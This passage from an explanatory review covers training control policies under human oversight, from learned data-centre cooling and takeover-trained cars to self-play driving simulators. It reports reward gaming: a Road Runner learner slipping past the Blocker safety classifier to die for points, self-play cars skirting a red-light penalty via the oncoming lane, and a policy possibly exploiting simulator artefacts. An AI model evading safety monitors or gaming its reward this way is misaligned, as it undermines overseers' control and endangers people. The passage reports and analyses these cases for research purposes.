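3. Reject a combination if a predicted measurement, plus the standard deviation of the ten predictions, exceeds its limit.
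4. Usually choose the combination with the lowest energy use after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of cases, give a bonus for disagreement instead and draw at random from the remaining combinations, favouring the most promising.

For example, if the water must stay below 7 °C, the system would reject an action with a predicted temperature of 6.8 °C and a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. It explored only among actions that it expected to be safe even on a cautious estimate. At one decision every five minutes, exploring 5% of the time meant about 14 exploratory actions a day. The team retrained the networks daily.

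The buildings' logs had the same problem as Google's. The existing controller followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied, and the first networks achieved low prediction error without using the actions at all. The engineers found this by changing one setting at a time in the networks' input and comparing the predicted effect with what they knew of the plant. For instance, at low demand, running two chillers should use more energy than running one. Reducing the 176 available measurements to 50 helped, but the networks still predicted the effect of some pumps incorrectly. The team eventually discarded the old logs and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the logs held about ten times as much data.

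During the three-month trials, BCOOLER and the existing controller ran on alternate days. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. These results are stronger evidence than a comparison with past performance, both because the controllers alternated and because Trane had already tuned the existing ones. The savings grew during the trials, but the growth can't be credited to learning alone, because the team fixed software faults and the weather cooled over the same months.

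### What the operators' constraints cost

Facility managers can easily recognise unacceptable situations, but they had never had to list them all in advance. For BCOOLER, they and the engineers wrote 59 constraints on the controls and 24 on the measurements. Some of these constraints conflicted, and at times no permitted action remained. BCOOLER then returned control to the existing controller, and a Trane operator had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume.

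Other constraints were stricter than necessary. Several times the team found the existing controller taking actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. Both controllers sometimes broke limits that were too tight. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax such constraints, a slow process that required the knowledge of cooling engineers. They did not measure how much extra energy was used because of the constraints.

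Slow effects also restricted what BCOOLER could learn. A chiller could switch on or off no more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Hand-written rules therefore decided how many chillers to run. BCOOLER did not control the order in which the chillers started, which could change only every few weeks.

### More recent deployments

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports over 2,000 hours of operation during 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The system learned entirely from logs, using 15 months of records from one room and 20 from the other, compared with the one week Google's researchers had tried.

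The team also built physical knowledge into the model, which links each sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units. Its predictions must be consistent forwards and backwards in time. As in other offline methods, training keeps the policy close to recorded actions. These restrictions probably explain much of why the logs were useful. In tests on 22 servers, a version without the time-consistency rule saved less energy.

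The operators first let the system control four cooling units per room, then six and finally all ten or eleven. It cut the ratio of these units' energy use to the servers' by 14% to 21%, and the researchers observed no safety violations. Some of the comparisons were between a few hours of ordinary control in May and results from the autumn. In a better-matched test, the learned policy ran four units for two weeks, then ordinary control ran them for the next two. The policy was more efficient at every level of server load.

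The percentages cover only the units in the server rooms, not the chillers that supply them. In one room, the units' electricity use fell from about 4.4% of the servers' use to 3.4%, so a 21% saving on the units equalled about 1% of the servers' electricity.

Vendors report newer results in less detail. FLUIX AI (2026) announced that its software had controlled the cooling of a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, for several months within limits set by the operators. The company reports no breaches of its service commitments and a 6.6% improvement in power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use. It used a model to estimate the energy saved, at 0.4 megawatt-hours a day.

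The industry still quotes Google's 2016 figure for cooling savings of up to 40%. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such savings are not always comparable and may reveal little about what another site could achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

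Systems still commonly fall back on conventional control. NTT's *AI in action saving energy cutting costs and keeping data centers cool* describes a system that discards the optimiser's suggestions if communication fails or a setting leaves its permitted range. Staff can also switch to conventional control at any time. This works well for cooling because the conventional controller can run the plant indefinitely, though with a higher electricity bill.

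## Learning from a safety driver: Wayve's first car and what followed

Unlike a cooling plant, an experimental car has no old controller to go back to when the learned one makes a mistake, so developers put a safety driver behind the wheel to take over. The takeover prevents an accident and also provides data. It marks a moment when the policy was failing, and the driver's actions over the next few seconds show what to do instead.

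### Distance as the reward

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) built a reward from the safety driver's takeovers alone. Their company, Wayve, was a British start-up founded in 2017. Their car, a 500 kg two-seat electric Renault Twizy, had to learn to follow its lane along 250 metres of private road. The policy had no map. It received the car's speed, its steering angle and images from one camera on the roof, and it chose a steering angle and a target speed.

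The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control. Speed added up over time is distance, so the total reward increased with the distance the car drove without a takeover.

The learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), was a standard off-policy method with two networks. One network, the critic, estimates Q, and the other, the actor, adjusts its actions to raise that estimate. The critic learns from the rule

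Q(s, a) = r + γ(1 − d) × Q(next state, actor's next action),

where d is 1 if the episode ends at this step and 0 otherwise. A takeover carries no penalty, but it sets d to 1 and so removes all later reward. Suppose the car earns 10 points per step and γ is 0.9, the value Wayve used. A car that could drive on forever would have a value of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If the driver will take over after three more steps, the value is only 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The critic therefore learns that steering towards the verge costs about 73 points, and the actor learns to avoid it.

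With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 35% of its value. This works for keeping to a lane, where a bad steering angle soon has visible results, but it would discount later rewards too heavily for choosing a lane well before a junction.

To explore, the system added random disturbances to the actor's commands. Small disturbances that fade quickly are easier for the safety driver to anticipate, but larger ones take the car into more varied situations, so their size was a compromise. An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

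After each takeover, the driver spent about ten seconds returning the car to the middle of the lane, while the onboard computer trained the networks for about 25 seconds. Sometimes the driver took over for a reason unrelated to how the car was driving, such as to make way for another vehicle. In those cases, an "undo" command erased the episode so that the critic didn't learn to avoid good driving.

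| Policy | Training on the road | Takeovers in the 250-metre test |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| Reinforcement learning from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 0 |

The best version first compressed each image into a short list of numbers using a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink an image and then rebuild it. Compression had helped little in Wayve's simulator, but it helped a great deal on the real road, where the images were more complex.

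The successful car drove 195.5 metres over its 11 training episodes, less than one length of the road. That is very little data for learning to steer from a camera. In 2007, Riedmiller and colleagues had taught a real car to follow a GPS path, but their reward required measuring the car's distance from the path, while Wayve's required only a person ready to take the wheel.

The test was also very small. The car drove the same road it had trained on, at no more than 10 km/h, with no junctions and no destination. The published figures are the best result for each method. By the rule of three, 250 metres without a takeover is consistent with one takeover every 83 metres. The 15 minutes exclude the team's earlier work in the simulator, where it chose the learning rate, the noise and other settings, and found that ending episodes early, before the car was in serious trouble, produced a better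 policy.

Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would become less useful as the car improved, because takeovers would become rarer. They also point out that a car rewarded only for distance might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain.

Later work has repeated the basic result with other algorithms. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle behaved almost randomly for its first 10,000 steps and needed frequent takeovers, but by 80,000 steps it completed its route alone.

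### Teaching a classifier to intervene

A person can easily supervise a car for 15 minutes, but many reinforcement learning methods need millions of steps. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used Atari games to test whether a person could supervise the start of training and a classifier could then take over. They designated certain game outcomes as catastrophic.

At each step, the person saw the game and the action the learner proposed. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the learner received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, on these decisions, and it did the blocking for the rest of training. They set its threshold to block too much rather than too little, because the aim was to prevent every catastrophe.

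| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, against one per 200 without oversight |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not noticeably slow learning.

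The Road Runner experiment went wrong because the learner could score more by dying at the right moment. The game then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths. A learner that tries enough actions will tend to find the gaps in a classifier, and it will keep using any that lead to extra reward.

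Removing the Blocker after training would not have been safe either. In a comparison where catastrophes were heavily penalized but not blocked, the learner never stopped causing them. The reason in Pong was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the learner played well, it rarely encountered the forbidden zone, so it forgot the danger and had to enter the zone again to relearn it. The network's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers stopped training and had the policy always take its most probable action, it attempted no catastrophes.

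They estimate the human labour as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, the person had to watch for 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The time was this short because the learner was still a beginner and attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. If the person had started with a learner this competent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores many rooms, the learner might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, and watching them would take at least a year.

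These catastrophes were also easy to prevent, because the team chose only ones that a last-moment action could avert and slowed the games so that the person could keep up.

### Corrections as examples to copy

Wayve's car learned from when its driver took over, but not from what the driver did next. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed to remedy compounding errors, learns from the expert's actions instead. During data collection, control can switch at random between the expert and the learner. The expert controls a fraction β of the steps on average, and β falls from round to round. The expert also gives the right action for the steps the learner controls.

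The advantage over plain copying depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. If a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states it visits, its total penalty over a T-step task exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the extra penalty is at most 0.3. A driver can usually straighten a car that has drifted slightly, which keeps u small. In the worst case, where one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

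DAgger is awkward for a human driver. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by feeling how the car responds. If control passes randomly between driver and learner, the steering seems to lag, the driver may overcorrect, and the car may become unstable. If the learner has full control, the driver's steering has no effect on the car. The recorded actions get worse in both cases.

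In the human-gated version, the learner drives until the person decides the situation is unsafe. The person then takes sole control until the car is back in a safe position, and only this recovery goes into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested the human-gated version on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, which the policy had to weave between. The test vehicle was real, but the road and obstacles existed only in a simulation that a second driver could see. All methods started from 10,000 recorded actions, and the policies then trained for five more rounds. In roughly a kilometre of testing per method, plain copying led to one collision and six departures from the road, DAgger to one of each, and the human-gated version to neither. They warn that so little driving provides limited statistical evidence. In fully simulated tests, DAgger became unstable in the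 later rounds, as the learner gained more control, which fits their explanation about lag.

They also used the takeovers to measure risk. Their policy was a group of networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the person took over. They set a threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the policy collided 12 times as often when it started in a situation above the threshold as when it started below it.

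The last round produced fewer corrections than planned because the policy by then rarely got into situations that needed correcting. Kelly and colleagues also say the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise and respond to danger quickly.

Robot developers have since combined these uses of takeovers. HIL-SERL stores corrections alongside the robot's own experience, and Physical Intelligence's RECAP also learns from both. RLIF, as described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so it does not assume that the correction was good. Most such systems still need an operator to watch continuously. *UniIntervene++* trains a second system to decide when to step in and what to do, with a person as backup.

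### The driver who was not watching

A few months before Wayve published its experiment, a test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo belonging to Uber was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

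- **5.6 seconds before impact:** the system detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle. It later switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path.
- **1.2 seconds:** it recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back its braking for one second in such cases, to avoid sudden stops over false alarms. It gave the driver no warning during that second.
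- **0.2 seconds:** it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.
- **0.02 seconds:** the driver began to steer. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

Uber's design relied on the driver to handle emergencies, but she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

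It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety arrangements. Uber had switched from two people per car to one about five months earlier. It seldom reviewed recordings from the driver-facing camera, although earlier checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Afterwards, Uber returned to two people per car and installed a system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds.

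The same problem can affect other people who supervise automated systems. The NTSB cites research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring on *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seems to work. People detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so as a driving policy improves, its supervisor becomes more likely to fail to take over when needed.

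A missed takeover also damages the training data. If the car in Tempe had been learning from Wayve's reward, every metre up to the collision would have counted as good driving.

Higher speeds make the job even harder. The people supervising Pong needed 0.8 seconds per observation. In that time, Wayve's car at its 10 km/h limit would travel about 2 metres, and Uber's car at 44 mph would travel about 16 metres.

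### Why late takeovers make poor targets

Drivers who do pay attention still take over late, or when they don't need to. Ren, Zeng and colleagues studied this in *Improving While Deployed* (2026), using logs from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars saved 30 seconds of driving before and after each takeover, and the team kept 11,162 of these recordings. Most of the takeovers involved navigation, lane changes or obstacles.

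The driving model plans six seconds ahead, so a simple way to train it is to have it predict the next six seconds of each recording. But if the safety driver takes control two seconds after a given moment, the target for that moment is two seconds of the model's own mistake followed by four seconds of correction. A model that copies this target learns to make the mistake and then swerve. Unnecessary takeovers cause a different problem. If a nervous driver interrupts a sensible lane change, the model learns to abandon such lane changes.

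Ren and colleagues repair the targets before training:

1. For each moment, they assemble 133 alternative paths. Five are the driver's correction, moved between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. The rest are 32 plans from the deployed model and three randomly altered copies of each.
2. They train a second network to score paths. It learns to prefer paths close to good recorded driving, and to give lower scores to recorded paths that led to a takeover.
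3. In the six seconds before a takeover, they replace the recorded path if an alternative scores clearly higher. They leave the other targets alone.
4. They retrain the planning part of the driving model on the result.

The scoring step is necessary because an earlier correction is not always better. On a sharply curved ramp, for example, applying the driver's steering earlier can take the car off the road.

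The test used scenes rebuilt from other takeover recordings. It was *closed-loop*, meaning the model's decisions changed the car's position and what its sensors detected next. The table gives the share of scenes in which the car passed the automated checks, such as one for collisions.

| Situation | Number of scenes | Deployed model | After copying takeovers | After refining them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
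| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Copying the takeovers removed about 15% of the deployed model's failures, and refining them removed about 37%. Copying made the model worse in two situations, but only by five scenes out of 245 and one out of 49, which is weak evidence that copying does harm. Refining's overall advantage of 37 scenes is more convincing.

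Timing mattered a great deal. When the alternatives included only a correction moved by half a second, the success rate was 75.25%, about the same as with plain copying. Replacing targets more freely also lowered the success rate slightly.

An important limitation of the test is that the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so a driver who would have braked for it in reality did not brake in the simulation. Ren and colleagues give no results from the retrained model on real roads.

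Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had addressed the same delay in March, entirely in simulation. Their supervisor was a rule-based program with complete information about the simulated scene. It took over for 2.5 seconds when, for example, it predicted a collision within one second. Their driving model, a VLA, generates a description of its intended action before it acts. There was no expert driving to copy for the second before each takeover, so the team trained the model to produce a suitable sentence for that second, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. They then used reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions of the same scenes.

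After three rounds, the share of routes completed without a violation rose from 64.84% to 73.73%, and a broader driving score rose from 84.79 to 89.72. In the first round, most of the gain in completed routes came from the takeover data alone. The warnings mainly increased the safety margin, raising the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. Training worked best when takeovers and the seconds before them made up a fifth of the examples, and worst without the original driving data.

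Gao and colleagues' results support teaching the model to act before the moment of takeover. But their supervisor was never distracted and never took over out of nervousness, so the results don't show how to handle mistaken human takeovers, the main difficulty in Ren and colleagues' data.

### Customers as supervisors

Uber paid its safety drivers, whereas Tesla sells a driver-assistance system to customers, who have to watch the road and take over when necessary, unpaid. Tesla's argument for this approach is scale. Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation about every 250 days. A customer fleet driving 10 million miles a day would encounter ten a day.

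Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, calls driver assistance a "false summit" because it looks closer to full autonomy than it is. An assistant that needs help once every 1,000 miles may seem nearly finished while a person is there to take over, but without a driver, the car would have an unhandled emergency every 1,000 miles. It would still need enormous improvement to drive alone. Waymo's predecessor at Google abandoned a motorway assistant after employees testing it stopped paying attention, as Waymo's then chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters in 2017.

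The companies also differ over technology. According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Tesla and Wayve both use end-to-end learning, in which a model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Waymo uses it too, but adds maps and hand-written rules, and says that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Waymo offers paid rides in about a dozen cities. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion and plans to supply its system for robotaxis on Uber's network and to carmakers such as Nissan. Nissan's technology chief finds it difficult to see how the system makes decisions.

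Tesla is right that a large fleet finds rare situations sooner, and the results from Ren and colleagues suggest that data from ordinary drivers' takeovers, once cleaned, can improve a model. But the Tempe evidence counts against relying on customers for safety. Customers have less training than Uber's drivers, who had at least three weeks, and they see less reason to watch as the system improves. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to Tesla crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

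Supervised miles are also poor evidence that a car can drive safely without a safety driver. When the driver takes over, the recording no longer shows what the car would have done. It might have braked half a second later and stopped safely, or it might have hit someone. To find out, a developer has to rebuild the scene in a simulator and run the policy from the moment the driver took over.

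## Driving practice in simulation: self-play and learned simulators

Replaying a recorded drive can't show what would happen if the policy steered differently, because the images show only what the camera saw along the path the car took. If the policy steers half a metre further left than the human driver did, the next frame still shows the road from the human's position, so a policy that trains on replays gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

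The company comma.ai develops the driver-assistance software openpilot. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, its researchers Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on recordings alone and two in closed-loop simulators built from recordings. They tested all three in MetaDrive, a separate hand-built simulator, starting the car slightly out of position.

| Training | Settled into a good lane position | Completed a lane change | Error in predicting human drivers' paths |
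|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Simulator that redraws recorded images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Simulator that generates new images | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy that predicted human driving most accurately drove the worst, so low prediction error on recorded driving is a poor guide to how well a policy will drive.

This closed-loop practice is enough for keeping to a lane. Learning to merge or cross a junction also requires other road users who respond to the car, which recordings can't provide.

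### Gigaflow: one policy in every car

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, made simulated traffic responsive by having the learner drive all of it. In *self-play*, a system trains against copies of itself, as Go programs do. The traffic drives better as the policy improves, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios.

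The Apple team built a simulator called Gigaflow that doesn't render images. Each car receives numbers describing its own motion, the nearby road edges and traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of up to 20 other road users. It doesn't receive their destinations or driving styles. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration.

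A driver earns 1 point for reaching each waypoint on its route. The penalty for a collision is

α + 0.1 × speed in metres per second,

where α is a random number between 0 and 3, drawn for each driver at the start of an episode. At 10 metres per second, a driver with α = 3 loses 4 points in a crash, while one with α = 0 loses only 1 point, the value of a single waypoint. The penalty for running a red light varies in the same way between 0 and 1. Smaller terms cover matters such as comfort and staying in lane.

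For each car it controls, the network receives that car's penalties as an input, so it can drive cautiously in one car and recklessly in another. A few cars even drive against the traffic. The network gets no information about other cars' penalties, so it has to cope with neighbours it can't predict. The designers also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and made up to 10% brake hard for no reason. They left these drivers' actions out of the training data, so the policy learned to avoid them without learning to imitate them.

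Discounting can make it worthwhile to run a long red light. With the discount factor of 0.999 per step, waiting ten seconds lowers the value of all later rewards by about 3%, but waiting two minutes lowers it by 33%. The team therefore kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training. The policy still waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. It simulates 7.2 million km of driving per hour, for under $5 per million km. A full training run takes less than ten days and covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. The driving takes place on eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road, which the simulator stretches and mirrors into 128 variants.

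Most of those kilometres are uneventful, so most advantages are close to zero. The system discards any step whose advantage is less than 1% of a running estimate of the largest advantage. This removed about 80% of the data, more than doubled the training speed and produced a better final policy. Useful data becomes scarcer as the policy improves, and this filtering is an effective remedy, but only where new experience is very easy to generate.

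The team tested a single policy on three public benchmarks without training it on data from any of them. The earlier systems had been built or trained for the benchmark they were tested on.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA: routes with staged hazards, average of three sets | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan: short scenes from recorded driving | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax: short scenes from Waymo's recordings | 99.2 | 94.3 |

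The researchers devised the Waymax score themselves, combining collisions, departures from the road and distance covered. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five, and was at fault in those. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into its car or the scene began with a collision.

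In a longer test, the policy drove about 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. But every other car in the test was a copy of the same policy with cautious settings, and the team had switched off the random disturbances used in training. The test shows that copies of the policy rarely have incidents when driving among themselves, which is much easier than driving among people. The team never tested the policy on a road, and the policy didn't have to recognise other road users from camera images.

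### Conventions that people don't share

Copies of one policy can learn habits that work well with each other but badly with humans. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found several such habits when they tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car approaching from a side road with a line where it should give way. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, when a person driving it would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the line from the policy changed who went first only once. The reward contained no penalty for crossing the line, so the cars had learned to settle who went first in some other way.

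The reward penalised a car for crossing the stop line on a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the policy had driven around the line through the oncoming lane.

The Tartu policies scored about 30 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. They used networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and at most 630 years of simulated driving, so the result doesn't refute Gigaflow, but it does show that repeating the approach requires getting many details right. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its reward was very similar to theirs.

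Engineers can add a penalty for each bad habit they notice. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use a small amount of human driving instead. They first clone a policy from the recordings, then train a new policy by self-play while minimising

ordinary reinforcement learning loss + λ × D(clone, policy).

D measures how far the policy's action probabilities differ from the clone's in situations that the new policy itself gets into, and λ sets how much this difference counts. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

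The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 scenes among replayed human drivers. The policy trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 0.7%, while an imitation-based system trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6%. However, adding the human data also increased how often the car left the road, from 0.6% of scenes to 1.4%. Because the replayed drivers couldn't react to the car, the test measures how well the policy fits in with recorded human driving but can't show how people would respond to it.

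### comma.ai: simulators made from recordings

Gigaflow has responsive traffic but no camera images. The simulators at comma.ai have realistic images, but traffic that responds much less.

The simpler version uses *reprojection*. It estimates the distance to each point in a recorded image, then redraws the scene as the camera would have seen it from a slightly different position. This works for shifts of up to about 4 metres. Larger shifts distort the picture too much, and at night reflections and headlights look wrong at smaller shifts. The method also treats the scene as fixed, so a neighbouring driver doesn't move away when the car swerves towards them.

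The other version uses a *world model*, a network that generates the next camera image from the previous images and the car's new position. The main model has 500 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings. It can in principle generate traffic that reacts to the car, because it creates every frame anew.

Both versions train the policy in the same way:

1. Start from a short stretch of a real recording.
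2. Let the policy choose an action, and calculate where the car would go, allowing for effects such as wind and delayed steering.
3. Produce the image that the camera would see from there.
4. Have a second network plan a human-like path from the car's current position to where the recorded car was several seconds later.
5. Train the policy to choose the action that begins this path, without seeing the future part of the recording.

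Suppose the policy drifts 40 cm towards the kerb. The human driver never did this, so the recording contains no correction to copy. But the recorded car was in the middle of its lane six seconds later, so the second network plans a path that curves back there. This path gives the policy the kind of label that an expert provides in DAgger, without needing an expert. The method uses no reward, so it is closed-loop imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

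Guiding the world model towards the recorded future probably also limits what a driving policy can learn in simulation. Traffic lights turn green and lane changes take place as they did in the recording, so a mistake that would have caused a crash may end harmlessly in the simulator.

The company released both policies in openpilot and collected data from 500 users over about two months. Drivers used the reprojection policy for 48% of the distance they travelled and the world-model policy for 52%. This is good evidence that policies trained in such simulators can steer real cars well enough for people to keep them switched on. It isn't evidence of safety, since drivers were supervising and Goff and colleagues give no rate of takeovers or crashes. The policies also controlled only the steering; conventional cruise control handled the speed.

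### CLEAR: reinforcement learning from camera images

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined camera images, traffic that moves by itself and a true reward. The Qualcomm team started with a VLA that had learned to drive by imitation in CARLA. They froze it and trained a small additional network to adjust its plans by shifting the path sideways at four points ahead and changing the speed. The reward increases with progress along the route and falls for minor faults, and a collision or red-light violation ends the episode with a penalty.

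Rendering images adds a lot of computation to every step. Each copy of CARLA needs about 6 GB of GPU memory, and the simulator often crashes. The team ran 64 copies on 32 older GPUs and put the driving model on eight newer ones. Training took about six days and used 100 million samples, or roughly 190 per second. Gigaflow, which renders no images and uses a much smaller network, processes about 1.2 million samples per second.

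The hardest test had 36 routes, each 1 to 2 km long. With imitation alone, the VLA had a driving score of 18.4 out of 100 and succeeded on none of the routes. After reinforcement learning, it scored 39.9 and succeeded on 25%. With only 10 million reinforcement learning samples, it scored 12.7, lower than with imitation alone, and with 40 million it scored 25.3. The team increased the number of samples per update along with the total, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

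On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 much shorter routes, CLEAR succeeded on 69.5%, slightly more than the 69.1% for the best earlier system. Reinforcement learning improved the overall score but not every skill. A version of CLEAR built on the same vision-language network as SimLingo, an earlier imitation-trained driver, gave way correctly more often than SimLingo (69% against 53%) but did worse on traffic signs (68% against 83%). Shi and colleagues have not yet transferred the policy to a real car.

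### From the simulator to the road

A policy can learn to exploit a simulator's errors. In comma.ai's reprojected images, distortion grows as the car moves away from the recorded path. A policy can use this distortion to judge how far the car has strayed and steer back, without learning anything about lanes. Real images have no such distortion. Goff and colleagues added noise to the image features during training, which limits the information that reaches the steering network to about 700 bits, too little to carry much of this fine detail. Both policies worked in real cars, which is consistent with the noise helping, but the team doesn't report how they would have performed without it.

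The evidence for *domain randomisation*, which means varying the simulator's physics during training, is more direct. The Tartu researchers multiplied each steering and acceleration command by a hidden random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. However, this test only covered transfer from one simulator to another, and a real car differs from the training simulator in more ways.

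Self-play policies also rely on information that a real car may not have. According to *Pictura* (2026), on-board sensors can hardly supply the complete list of nearby objects that Gigaflow's cars receive. *Pictura* instead draws each scene as simple shapes from the driver's viewpoint, which is fast enough for self-play and closer to a camera image. *DriveZero* (2026) keeps the list but trains on a mixture of accurate lists and flawed ones that real on-board systems produced. The resulting policy, trained by self-play without copying human driving, has controlled a small fleet of real vehicles, including on a crowded city road. A demonstration like this doesn't show how often such a car makes mistakes.

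Rare events are harder to cover. Self-play produces many unusual interactions between vehicles, and PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for using it to train autonomous trucks. But it can't produce a mattress falling off a lorry unless someone has programmed mattresses into the simulator. Recordings contain real rare events, but only those a fleet has already encountered. Image-generating simulators such as the Waymo World Model can create new ones, but the rarer the event, the fewer real recordings there are to check the result against.

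### Will robots learn the same way?

Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots in general will follow this route, by analogy with language models. Those models first learned to imitate text from the internet and then better examples written by people. They still gave confident wrong answers and treated their own earlier mistakes as evidence. In Vedder's account, reinforcement learning largely fixed this, because a model that can't recover from a mistake fails the task and scores badly.

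He says robot models are now at the imitation stage and are similarly unreliable. Companies improve them by having people correct their mistakes, as in DAgger, but repeating this for every new task would take too much labour. He therefore expects the next stage to be reinforcement learning in conventional simulators built from real scenes, with the trained policy then transferred to the real robot. Some companies are already working on this. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes turning one physical task into many simulated variants for training and testing.

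In CLEAR, reinforcement learning took an imitation-trained driver from completing no routes to completing a quarter of them, which supports the order Vedder proposes. Results from walking robots support the use of simulators. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, cites the robotics company Figure, whose robot walked without further adjustment after training in simulation, but adds that the method works less well for many other tasks.

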